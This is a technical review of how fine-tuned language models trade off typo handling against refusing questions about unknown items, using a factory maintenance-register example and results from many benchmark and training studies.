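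The positive correlation also comes mostly from weak models that did badly at everything, such as the three Phi-3 models. Among the 17 models with a robustness of at least 0.80, the correlation falls to +0.06. Some of that fall is expected, because a narrower range of scores usually weakens a correlation. Still, robustness barely predicted grounding among the models that a company would consider using.

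The scores on misspelled questions can be separated from the rest of robustness.

| Measure | Correlation with grounding |
|---|---|
| Robustness | +0.38 |
| Score on misspelled questions | +0.46 |
| Score on original questions | +0.45 |
| Loss from misspelling | −0.09 |

Models that scored well on misspelled questions tended to refuse better, but the correlation was nearly identical for questions without typos. General ability probably explains both correlations. The drop in score from the original questions to the misspelled ones isolates the ability to read typos better, and it had almost no correlation with grounding. This is weak evidence, however, because the drops were at most 5 points and the published scores are rounded to whole points.

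These results are compatible with the strong negative correlations in *HalluLens* and *RefusalBench*. Those correlations compare refusing too much with refusing too little, and a model that starts to refuse more often will usually do more of the first and less of the second. Reading typos is a different skill, so a model can correct PMUP-417 to PUMP-417 without becoming less likely to refuse CRANE-530. The trade-off applies only to ambiguous codes such as PUMP-471.

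### The same model before and after distillation

Comparing different models can hide a trade-off within a single one. FailSafeQA comes close to a before-and-after test with one pair, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and a version of it that DeepSeek trained on text written by its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. After this training, called *distillation*, robustness rose from 0.82 to 0.89 and grounding fell from 0.45 to 0.38.

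This result looks like the suggested trade-off, although the whole fall in grounding came from the missing-document version, where the score dropped from 0.40 to 0.27. Both models scored 0.50 with an irrelevant document. The gain in robustness is about 15 examples out of 220, which is large enough that it is probably real.

The test includes three more distilled models, and the pattern is different for each.

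| Original model | Misspelled questions | Robustness | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.92 → 0.97 | 0.82 → 0.89 | 0.45 → 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.70 → 0.64 | 0.65 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.94 → 0.90 | 0.86 → 0.82 | 0.68 → 0.35 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0.94 → 0.97 | 0.85 → 0.86 | 0.79 → 0.39 |

Grounding fell after distillation in all four pairs, while the score on misspelled questions rose in two and fell in two. In the two pairs where the misspelling score fell, grounding still dropped by 35 and 33 points. This is evidence against the idea that the distilled models refuse less because they handle typos better.

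Only the Llama 3.3 pair is a direct comparison, because DeepSeek distilled the other three models from base models rather than from the instruction-trained versions in the table. The lack of that training may explain some of their low grounding. Kamble and colleagues also limited replies to 2,048 tokens where they could, which may have cut off some of the distilled models' longer reasoning. Whatever the cause, a company that replaced Qwen 2.5 (32B) with its distilled counterpart would have seen typo handling improve by 3 points and might not have noticed that proper refusals had halved.

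### A missing document is not an unknown item

FailSafeQA's unanswerable questions differ from CRANE-530 in what the model has to detect. Some come with no document, which leaves an obvious gap in the prompt, and Kamble and colleagues point out that ordinary software could detect a failed upload before the question reaches the model. Others come with a document that has nothing to do with the question. In the factory's case, the model has learned the right register, which covers other machines of the same kind, and only one entry is absent. The questions in *RefusalBench* that lack a single fact are a closer match, although there too the model can search a text in its prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model has to rely on its memory of which codes it was taught.

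The misspellings differ as well. More than half are spacing errors, such as "news paper" for "newspaper", and nearly a quarter replace a word with a similar-looking one. Only about a fifth are common misspellings from Wikipedia's list. The document also shows the correct spelling of most of the important terms, so a model can often match a misspelled word to the text. The factory's model can't do this.

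FailSafeQA's questions with a missing or irrelevant document are all correctly spelled, so it has no equivalent of the misspelled unknown item CRNAE-530. A version closer to the factory's problem would keep the right annual report and ask about a subsidiary that doesn't appear in it, once with the name spelled correctly and once with two letters swapped.

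## Can a confidence threshold separate typos from unknown items?

The simplest way to stop invented answers is to set a confidence threshold. If the model's confidence reaches the threshold, the factory's software passes on the answer. Otherwise, the software replies that the code is not in the register. This works for both typos and unknown codes only if the model is more confident about the misspelled PMUP-417 than about the unknown CRANE-530.

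A common measure of confidence uses the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of its answer. Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Unsure but Certain*, take their geometric mean,

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

If "90" has a probability of 0.64 and "days" has a probability of nearly 1, the confidence is about √0.64 = 0.8. That is too high, because only the number was in doubt, so the factory would do better to use the probability of the number alone. One can also measure confidence by asking the model whether its answer is true, or by repeating the question and counting how often the answers agree.

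### A worked example

Suppose a model always gives an interval, with the following confidence. The figures are invented.

| Query | Confidence | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| PUMP-417 | 0.98 | right |
| VALVE-208 | 0.97 | right |
| MOTOR-655 | 0.95 | right |
| PUMP-902 | 0.93 | right |
| PMUP-417 (typo) | 0.80 | right |
| PUMP-471 (near-miss item) | 0.75 | wrong |
| VLAVE-208 (typo) | 0.70 | right |
| CRANE-530 (unknown item) | 0.60 | wrong |
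| MOTRO-655 (typo) | 0.55 | right |
| CRNAE-530 (misspelled unknown item) | 0.40 | wrong |

*Coverage* is the share of queries that the system answers at a given threshold, and *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Typos of known codes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 30% (3 of 10) | 0 of 3 |
| 0.50 | 90% | 22% (2 of 9) | 0 of 3 |
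| 0.65 | 70% | 14% (1 of 7) | 1 of 3 |
| 0.78 | 50% | 0% (0 of 5) | 2 of 3 |
| 0.90 | 40% | 0% (0 of 4) | 3 of 3 |

A threshold that stops every invented interval also refuses at least two of the three typos, although the model had read all three correctly.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It doesn't require a fixed threshold. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The 7 right and 3 wrong answers here form 21 pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 0.86. But the four clean codes account for 12 of those 18. When only the typos are compared with the unknown items, the right answer has higher confidence in 6 of 9 pairs, an AUROC of 0.67. The factory should report this second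 figure separately.

Confidence is *calibrated* if answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration makes it easy to choose a threshold. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) shows that if a wrong answer costs Cₑ and referring a query to a person costs Cᵣ, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is 1 − Cᵣ/Cₑ. If a wrong interval costs as much as ten referrals, the threshold is 0.9. The reasoning is much the same as in penalty scoring.

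Calibration doesn't improve the ranking, however. Developers often calibrate a model by rescaling its confidence, which keeps the answers in the same or nearly the same order and can't move MOTRO-655 above CRANE-530. When Yadav and colleagues rescaled one model's confidence on misspelled questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 0.61 to 0.13, but the AUROC stayed at 0.575.

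### Sketches of known objects and photographs of new ones

*ImageNet-OOD* compares the two kinds of odd input directly, though with images instead of text. The study took 13 networks trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object, and collected 31,807 images of 637 other kinds. It then measured how well a network's confidence in its top label separated known objects from new ones.

| Form of the known objects | AUROC against new objects |
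|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 0.798 |
| Corrupted photographs, such as blurred or noisy ones | 0.555 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.480 |
| Sketches | 0.464 |

On average, the networks were slightly more likely to be confident about a new object than about a sketch of a known one. A threshold that accepted most of the sketches would therefore have accepted most of the new objects too. The researchers also tried eight more elaborate detectors. On all three kinds of altered image, none beat plain confidence, and one scored only 0.263 on sketches.

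Part of the drop occurred because the networks misidentified many of the altered images, and low confidence is appropriate for a wrong label. Under failure detection, which accepts only correctly identified images, plain confidence scored between 0.76 and 0.81 on the altered sets. Confidence was thus a fair guide to whether a label was right, but not to whether the object was known. For the factory, this means a threshold could keep out many wrong intervals, but its refusals would not show whether a code is missing from the register or only misspelled.

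### Tests on text

In tests on text, odd spelling makes confidence less useful, which is consistent with the result for images. But the tests described here contain no unknown items, so they can't fully confirm that result.

Yadav and colleagues gave school mathematics problems to four models, with and without swapped characters. With the swaps, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.741 to 0.628 for Llama 3 (8B), but only from 0.624 to 0.612 for Qwen 2.5 (7B). The other two were diffusion models, which fill in an answer over several steps rather than writing it from left to right. The accuracy of one of them, LLaDA, fell from 56% to 37%, while its average confidence fell only from 0.988 to 0.982. Yadav and colleagues suggest that such a model turns the misspelled problem into a different but coherent one and solves that one consistently.

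A typo can therefore lead to errors that no threshold would catch, as well as false refusals. For example, the model may mistake PMUP-417 for PUMP-902 and answer with full confidence.

Yadav and colleagues asked LLaDA each problem ten more times and measured how often the new answers agreed with the original. This raised the AUROC on misspelled problems from 0.575 to 0.842 but took eleven times as much computation. The method might also help with unknown items if the model generates a different interval for CRANE-530 each time, but not if it always gives the interval of the same similar machine.

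Asking the model to judge its own answer is also vulnerable to typos. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on true and false statements, using both the probability a model gave to "true" when asked about a statement and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. On simple, clean statements, each method separated true from false with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 (8B). The scores fell as typos, unusual word order or translation made the statements less like ordinary text, and they fell faster for the model's own judgement than for the classifiers.

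### A 95% promise meets ordinary typing

Brom and Weigang measured how typos affect an existing confidence threshold. They tested *typed decision models*, which take a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. These models don't write free text, so they could not invent a service interval. The right option was also always on the list, so the test had no equivalent of CRANE-530.

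The texts were voice assistant requests in Portuguese and English, with five possible intents each. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on one set of 1,000 clean requests, aiming for at least 95% accuracy among the decisions that passed, and checked them on another 1,000. They required strong evidence that the true accuracy was above the target. Simply taking the lowest threshold that reached the target in the sample missed demanding targets about half the time on clean text, because that rule favours thresholds whose sample accuracy was high by chance.

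They then added five kinds of noise to the second set:

- keyboard typos in 5%, 10% or 20% of the words (a neighbouring key, or a missing, doubled or swapped letter),
- swapped neighbouring words,
- lower case without punctuation,
- missing accents, and
- a mixture of all of these.

The results below are for the mixture with typos in 10% of the words. The last two columns give the share of repeated threshold choices that missed the 95% target.

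| Model | Language | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Missed target, clean | Missed target, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | Portuguese | 95.0% | 93.9% | 0% | 15% |
| Jev | English | 96.1% | 94.8% | 0% | 75% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | Portuguese | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 100% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | English | 97.3% | 93.9% | 0% | 97% |
| Laya, not fine-tuned | Portuguese | 73.2% | 64.6% | 18% | 98% |
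| Laya, not fine-tuned | English | 81.6% | 74.4% | 1% | 18% |

Across all the conditions with typos, the promise broke in 11 of 12 for the fine-tuned Laya and in 9 of 12 for Jev.

These rates show how often the thresholds missed the target, but not by how much. The fine-tuned Laya was already more than 95% accurate on clean text, so its thresholds let nearly every request through, about 999 in 1,000 for Portuguese. Its accuracy on all noisy Portuguese requests was 93.9%, so it probably missed the target by only about one percentage point. That is a small loss for a voice assistant, but it breaks a guarantee, and the confidence scores would not have alerted the operator.

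In a separate experiment, Brom and Weigang searched for the most damaging typos in 200 requests per language. In Portuguese, one such typo changed the fine-tuned Laya's decision on 27.5% of requests, and three changed it on 77.5%. Among the decisions that changed, the median confidence before the typo was 0.9999. In one English example, the model classified "open temperature" as a weather query with a confidence of 0.9993, but "open temprature" as a request to play music.

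The search was for the worst typo, so 27.5% is much higher than the rate for accidental ones. The 0.9999 confidence is for the clean text, but a deployed system receives only the misspelled text, and its threshold applies to the confidence in the new decision. That confidence was 0.33 for "open temprature", so almost any threshold would have stopped the error. In a Portuguese example it was 0.92, which many thresholds would let through. The experiment shows that high confidence in PUMP-417 is no evidence that the model will recognise PMUP-417, so the factory has to test the misspelled code.

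Brom and Weigang recommend choosing the threshold on queries that resemble real traffic, including typos (training on noisy text also helped). The factory's sample also needs a realistic share of unknown items. In the worked example, doubling the number of unknown items raises the selective risk at a threshold of 0.65 from 14% to 25% with the same model.

### Signals of familiarity inside the model

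A model's internal activations may distinguish known from unknown names better than its output probabilities do. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for this distinction in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 (8B). Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, in all four categories.

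Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these components affect refusals by changing them and asking 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" component made Gemma 2 (2B) refuse almost every question, and also a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that component's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" component reduced them slightly and led the model to make up facts about an invented player, Wilson Brown. The "unknown" component seems to work partly by reducing how much attention later parts of the model pay to the name, which makes facts about it harder to retrieve. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma, and in Llama the "known" component did not reduce refusals.

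The signal is far from a perfect detector. Ferrando and colleagues tested it on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" component was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 (2B), 55% in Gemma 2 (9B) and 76% in Llama. Some titles may have appeared in the training data anyway, for example because an older song has the same name.

There is very little evidence on misspelled names. Among their illustrations, Ferrando and colleagues show the "unknown" component firing on both "Michael Joordan", a typo, and "20 Angry Men", an invented film with a title close to a real one. The signal doesn't separate the typo from the unknown item in these two examples, but they are too few to be a test, and the paper doesn't systematically compare correct and misspelled names.

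*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) examines a different signal that may survive typos, single neurons that respond consistently to one well-known name. In Qwen2.5-7B, most misspellings and rewordings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron as the correct name. Reversing that neuron's effect removed most of the model's ability to recall facts about Obama but hardly changed its recall of facts about Donald Trump. The researchers found a neuron with a similarly specific effect for 131 of 200 names. When they replaced a name with "X" and activated its neuron, a right answer appeared among the model's five most likely next tokens for 63% of the questions it could normally answer, compared with 2% when they activated another name's neuron.

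In principle, the two signals could be combined. PMUP-417 and CRANE-530 would both look unfamiliar, but only PMUP-417 would activate a register entry's neuron, the one for PUMP-417. This may not work, because the spelling test covered only one extremely famous name, the effects were weaker in other models, and a code that the model saw only in fine-tuning may have no neuron of its own. Near-miss items could also activate the wrong neuron. In the list of neurons published by Yona and colleagues, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) points to the same difficulty. In five models, scores for grouping mentions of the same entity and separating mentions of different entities ranged from 0.66 to 0.9.

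Detecting the typo itself is easier but less useful. Yadav and colleagues trained a simple classifier on LLaDA's activations, and it distinguished clean from misspelled prompts almost perfectly (AUROC about 0.997). Its AUROC for predicting which answers were right was 0.533, close to chance. At the factory, such a detector would flag both PMUP-417 and CRNAE-530.

### Remedies outside the model

Unlike the developer of a general chatbot, the factory has a complete list of the known items. Ordinary software can check a typed code against this list before or after the model processes it. The table compares several ways of using the list, assuming the model has learned the intervals.

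| Remedy | PMUP-417 | CRANE-530 | PUMP-471 (near-miss item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct to the closest entry, then ask the model | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Answer only exact matches | False refusal | Right | Right |
| Answer if exactly one entry is within one edit | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Ask "Did you mean …?" if one entry is within one edit | Right after a "yes" | Right | Right after a "no" |
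| Use a stricter confidence threshold for inexact matches | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

Spelling correction does the most harm when it has no limit, because it turns CRANE-530 into VALVE-208, the closest entry. A general spellchecker may turn PMUP into PUMP, but it has no basis for correcting digits. If the software replaces PUMP-471 with PUMP-417 before the question reaches the model, the model receives an ordinary question with no sign that a caveat is needed, so the software should pass on the original spelling too.

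Exact lookup prevents every invented answer about a missing code but also rejects every typo. Software that finds personal data in text has a similar problem. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a tool that relies on exact patterns had an F1 score of 0.66 on misspelled data, compared with 0.87 for a language model. Lookup also fails when the technician types "the coolant pump" instead of a code. A language model can work out which entry the phrase refers to, and the software can then check that the entry exists.

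*Lookup within one edit* handles most typos in a small register like the factory's. It fails on near-miss items and on crowded lists such as the earlier table of 200 three-letter codes, where a typo is often one edit from several codes.

A clarifying question resolves both cases if the user knows the answer. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that linguists distinguish errors, which come from not knowing the right form, from mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness. A technician who mistyped the code will recognise PUMP-417 at once, but one who misremembers it may say "yes" to anything plausible. Including a description, as in "Did you mean PUMP-417, the coolant pump?", gives the second technician a better chance of noticing a mismatch. The question also takes time, and it is useless if another program sends the queries and nobody is there to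 reply.

*Separate thresholds* let the factory trust exact matches more than inexact ones. In the worked example, they would protect the clean codes but leave the typos and unknown items in one group, with the same AUROC of 0.67. Grouping the codes by edit distance works better. The software can refuse CRANE-530 and CRNAE-530 because no entry is close. The near-miss PUMP-471 is then the only code one edit from an entry that could still cause an error.

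Too many groups would leave too little data for each threshold. Even with no errors, the cautious rule that Brom and Weigang used needs 58 accepted queries to support a 95% target and 298 to support a 99% target. When they set one threshold per intent, each intent had only about 17 queries. At the 99% target, the cautious rule accepted no queries, while the simpler rule missed the target in 34% to 85% of the trials.

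For a fixed register, it is probably best to answer exact matches, ask about codes that are one edit from an entry, and decline the rest. The factory should then test the model alone as well as the whole system, since the lookup may hide the fact that the model would invent an interval for every crane. A chatbot that answers general questions has no complete list to check against, so it has to rely on thresholds and what the model learned in training.

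## What does supervised fine-tuning do to refusal and to typo handling?

Supervised fine-tuning on definite answers can make a model less likely to refuse unknown items. Adding refusals to the training data reverses this but also causes false refusals. Training on misspelled text improves typo handling, but the typo studies described here did not test whether the model still refused unknown items afterwards.

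### Why definite answers discourage refusal

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For one training example it is

L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example answer. Only the probability of the example answer matters. Suppose the model gives "90 days" a probability of 0.6 for PUMP-417. The loss is about −ln 0.6 = 0.51, whether the remaining 0.4 goes to "60 days" or to "I don't know". An invented interval therefore adds no more to the loss than an honest refusal.

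The loss also falls if the model stops refusing before it has learned any machine's interval. Suppose it knows only that the register's four intervals are 30, 60, 90 and 180 days. If it gives each a probability of 25%, its loss is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 per question. If it keeps half the probability for "I don't know", each interval gets 12.5% and the loss rises to ln 8 ≈ 2.08. The model can therefore learn to always answer with an interval before it learns which interval belongs to which machine. Nothing in the examples limits this habit to codes in the register, so the model can also start giving an interval for CRANE-530.

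*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises two earlier findings that fit this account. Fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions much as their training examples did, and newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The register's codes are all unfamiliar to the factory's model at first, and each has an interval.

### What happens as a model learns new facts

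Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how fine-tuning a model on new facts affects the facts it already has. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". Before fine-tuning, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They then used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

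| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most probable answer always right | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most probable answer never right, but some sampled answers right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of Unknown facts and tested it on other questions. The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than the rest. When Unknown facts made up half of the set, test accuracy peaked at 43.0%, when the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the Unknown ones. By the time it had learned them all, accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. Across all the sets, learning Unknown facts equal to 10% of the training data lowered test accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. For a model trained only on Unknown facts, accuracy on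 HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

These results concern confident errors about known items. Every test question had an answer, so the results are only indirect evidence about CRANE-530. Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing Unknown facts from the training data. Neither would help the factory, which is fine-tuning the model to teach it facts it doesn't know.

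*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the decline in newer models. In Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), accuracy on known facts left out of the training data peaked at 93%, then fell to 78% as the model learned new facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training data contained no new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues also tested why this happens by teaching the model which countries made-up places were in. Some places had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million facts about the name-like places, the model's accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points, but with random identifiers it never dropped by more than 4. Both sets of examples had the same form, so a general habit of answering can't explain the difference. The researchers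 conclude that new facts mainly disrupt facts about similar names. If so, training on codes like PUMP-417 may do little damage to the model's general knowledge. But they measured forgetting, not refusal, and a model that keeps its general knowledge can still invent an interval for CRANE-530.

Their remedy for training that must add facts is *self-distillation*, which penalises the model when its output probabilities move away from those of a frozen earlier copy. This cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts nearly as well as without it. Updating only the attention layers also prevented most of the forgetting, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

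### Losing the ability to admit ignorance

In *Don't Make It Up*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured refusal directly. They took two chat models whose developers had already trained them to admit ignorance, fine-tuned them on facts about invented entities from one dataset (TOFU or PISTOL), and tested them on questions from the other. When asked when the fictitious Jaime Vasquez discovered a talent for writing, Llama 3 (8B) at first apologised that it had no information about this person. After ordinary fine-tuning on PISTOL, it answered "16".

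The *IDK score* is the highest similarity between a reply and any item on a list of typical admissions of ignorance, based on numerical representations of the sentences. Even a perfect admission scores only about 0.65, because real replies also mention details of the question. A score below 0.5 usually means the model did not refuse.

Their method, SEAT, has two parts. *Sparse training* freezes randomly selected weights so that fine-tuning changes less of the model. *Entity perturbation* replaces the names in the training examples with invented names of the same type, then penalises the model if its output on these examples differs from the original model's. For example, the factory could replace PUMP-417 with an invented code, and the model would learn to keep treating that code as unknown.

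| Model and training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sparse training only | SEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B), PISTOL | 0.397 | 0.421 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3 (8B), TOFU | 0.390 | 0.378 | 0.631 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), PISTOL | 0.289 | 0.294 | 0.622 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), TOFU | 0.431 | 0.471 | 0.642 |

All the models learned their training answers almost perfectly, so SEAT did not preserve refusal by preventing learning. SEAT seems to need both sparse training and the penalty on altered names. Llama 3 trained on PISTOL scored only 0.324 with the penalty alone.

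The comparison includes no IDK score for the original models, so the 0.65 ceiling has to serve as the "before" value. The IDK score is an average similarity, so it can't be converted into the number of invented answers. A count of refusals would be more useful to the factory.

### Training on refusals

The most direct remedy is to include refusals in the training data. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) first had a model answer every training question. They then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model had got the question right, and "I am unsure" if it had got it wrong. After fine-tuning, the model follows each answer with one of these phrases, and "I am unsure" counts as a refusal. The next table shows how often three older models refused questions about invented concepts.

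| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA (3B) | 7% | 1% | 96% |
| LLaMA (7B) | 2% | 21% | 99% |
| LLaMA (13B) | 5% | 2% | 98% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the refusal rate in two models and raised it in the third. Unlike the chat models in *Don't Make It Up*, these models rarely refused before fine-tuning, so their refusal rates could not fall far. The high rates for R-Tuning are weak evidence on their own, since a model that expressed uncertainty about everything would have scored 100%.

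Training a model to refuse can reduce the number of answerable questions it gets right. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to Unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, accuracy among attempted answers rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but the model attempted only 58.7% of the test questions. Per hundred questions, it gave about 36 right answers instead of 43, and 22 wrong ones instead of 57. That is a good tradeoff if errors do serious harm, but technicians would notice the missing right answers.

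Zhu, Ma and colleagues propose two causes of such false refusals in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024). First, very similar questions can receive opposite labels because the model happened to get one right and the other wrong. Second, labels can go out of date because the model can become able to answer a question during fine-tuning while the answer in its training example is still "I don't know". Their method, CRaFT, leaves out examples likely to cause either problem. The table shows results for Llama 3 (8B) on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions.

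| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Usual refusal training | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
| CRaFT | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

CRaFT refused more often here than the usual method, although Zhu and colleagues present it as a remedy for false refusals. It also gave fewer right answers in seven of their eight comparisons. It does better on their own score, the percentage of right answers minus k times the percentage of wrong ones, because it avoided enough wrong answers to outweigh the right answers it lost. Here k is the original model's ratio of right to wrong answers, about 2. In both methods, four out of five training examples were refusals, which may explain some of the refusals in testing.

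In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) changed the example answers as well as adding refusals. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims and asks the base model several questions about each one. Another model then removes claims that the base model can't recall consistently, and writes a refusal if too little is left. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3 (4B) on the original and the rewritten answers, then tested both versions on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The false-refusal rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

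| Unanswerable questions | Abstention recall, original → rewritten | False-refusal rate, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Real questions with an invented noun | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

The rewritten data raised recall on all three tests but roughly doubled false refusals.

A further experiment suggests that refusal examples do little if the other examples contradict them. Becker and colleagues made three training sets, each with 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and varied only how many of the factual claims in the answers the base model already knew. They then asked each trained model for biographies of 500 people. The model refused 214 times when the base model had known all the claims, 13 times when it had known half, and 4 times when it had known none. The answers also differed somewhat in length,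 but hardly enough to explain the gap. Because the factory's register consists entirely of new facts, a few hundred refusals may not be enough to offset thousands of answers about codes that the model had never encountered.

### Which examples teach refusal

Training on varied refusal examples helps a model refuse new kinds of request. Yunis and colleagues trained Mistral (7B) to accept certain tasks and refuse others, then tested it on kinds of request in neither group. The table compares fine-tuning with a plain instruction in the prompt and with *circuit breakers*, a method that alters the model's internal activations for requests it should refuse.

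| Accepted tasks | Method | Refused trained kinds | Refused new kinds | Falsely refused accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification and writing | Instruction only | 70% | 42% | 10% |
| Classification and writing | Fine-tuning | 95% | 28% | 1% |
| Classification and writing | Circuit breakers | 100% | 79% | 10% |
| Mathematics and programming | Instruction only | 33% | 28% | 16% |
| Mathematics and programming | Fine-tuning | 99% | 52% | 0% |
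| Mathematics and programming | Circuit breakers | 100% | 96% | 16% |

In the first setting, the fine-tuned model refused new kinds of request less often than the model given only an instruction. Fine-tuning did much better when its refusal examples covered more kinds of task. Yunis and colleagues recommend it when such varied examples are available, partly because circuit breakers are hard to tune. Off-topic requests are easier to recognise than missing codes, so the factory probably needs even more varied refusal examples.

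In *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026), Luo, Wang and colleagues traced abstention back to individual training examples. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how slightly changing the weight of one example would alter the trained model's behaviour. For four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they selected the examples with the largest estimated effect on abstention, in either direction, and changed 2.5% of the training data.

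Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Replacing their answers with refusals consistently raised abstention recall, and replacing them with definite answers lowered it. Both changes worked better on the selected examples than on random ones. One selected question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and its original answer was a confident comparison. The gains were largest for questions with unknown answers or false premises, the two types used to select the examples. The researchers found no substantial loss of precision.

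The factory could apply this without calculating influence scores. It could search its training data for questions that have no answer in the register but were answered anyway, and rewrite those answers before adding new refusals.

### Could separating similar names harm typo recovery?

SEAT could cause false refusals if its altered names are too close to real ones. Suppose the factory alters PUMP-417 by changing or moving single characters, and gets PUMP-471 and PMUP-417. The original model knows neither code, so the penalty trains the new model to keep treating both as unknown. The model should refuse questions about PUMP-471 if it is a near-miss item, but it should answer questions about PMUP-417, which is a typo for PUMP-417. Shen and colleagues used invented names rather than misspelled ones, and their reported tests don't cover typos.

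The explanation of forgetting from Kaplan and colleagues gives a more general reason for concern. They treat a model's factual memory as a store in which each name has a numerical representation, k. When the model learns an answer for one name, the score of that answer for another name changes in proportion to the overlap between the two:

change ∝ k₁ · k₂.

If this also holds for codes, learning "90 days" for PUMP-417 makes "90 days" more likely for every code with a similar representation. That helps the model answer correctly when a user mistypes the code as PMUP-417, but it also makes the model more likely to give "90 days" wrongly for PUMP-471, a different item. Training that made the representations of all similar codes less alike would reduce errors on PUMP-471 but make the model worse at recognizing the typo. These are predictions, since Kaplan and colleagues did not test misspellings.

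The model would have to learn which small differences matter, so the training data should include both misspelled known codes with their intervals and near-miss codes with refusals. But Zhu and colleagues blame false refusals on similar questions with opposite labels, and this data would contain such pairs. The labels here at least follow a rule, because the factory can define which strings count as typos, whereas the labels for general knowledge questions depend on which answers the model happened to get right. The factory should still check the false-refusal rate on misspelled codes before and after it adds near-miss codes to the training data.

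### Training on typos

Fine-tuning on clean text can reduce the harm from typos. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese tests, a mixture of typos and other noise lowered Laya's accuracy by 8.6 points before fine-tuning and 3.4 points afterwards. The most damaging single typo changed 69% of decisions before fine-tuning and 27.5% afterwards.

They then repeated the fine-tuning with noise in half of the training requests. Averaged over three runs, accuracy on noisy Portuguese requests rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, which recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. Accuracy on noisy English requests rose by 0.8 points. Accuracy on clean text was 0.3 points higher in both languages, which could be due to chance. The method needed no new labels, since a program can misspell existing requests. The training and test requests had the same kinds of noise, so the gain may be smaller for real users' errors.

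None of this shows how noise training affects refusal, because the right option was always on Laya's list. The earlier noise-training studies by Sengupta and colleagues and by Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas did not test unknown items either, and the refusal studies report no results on misspelled names.

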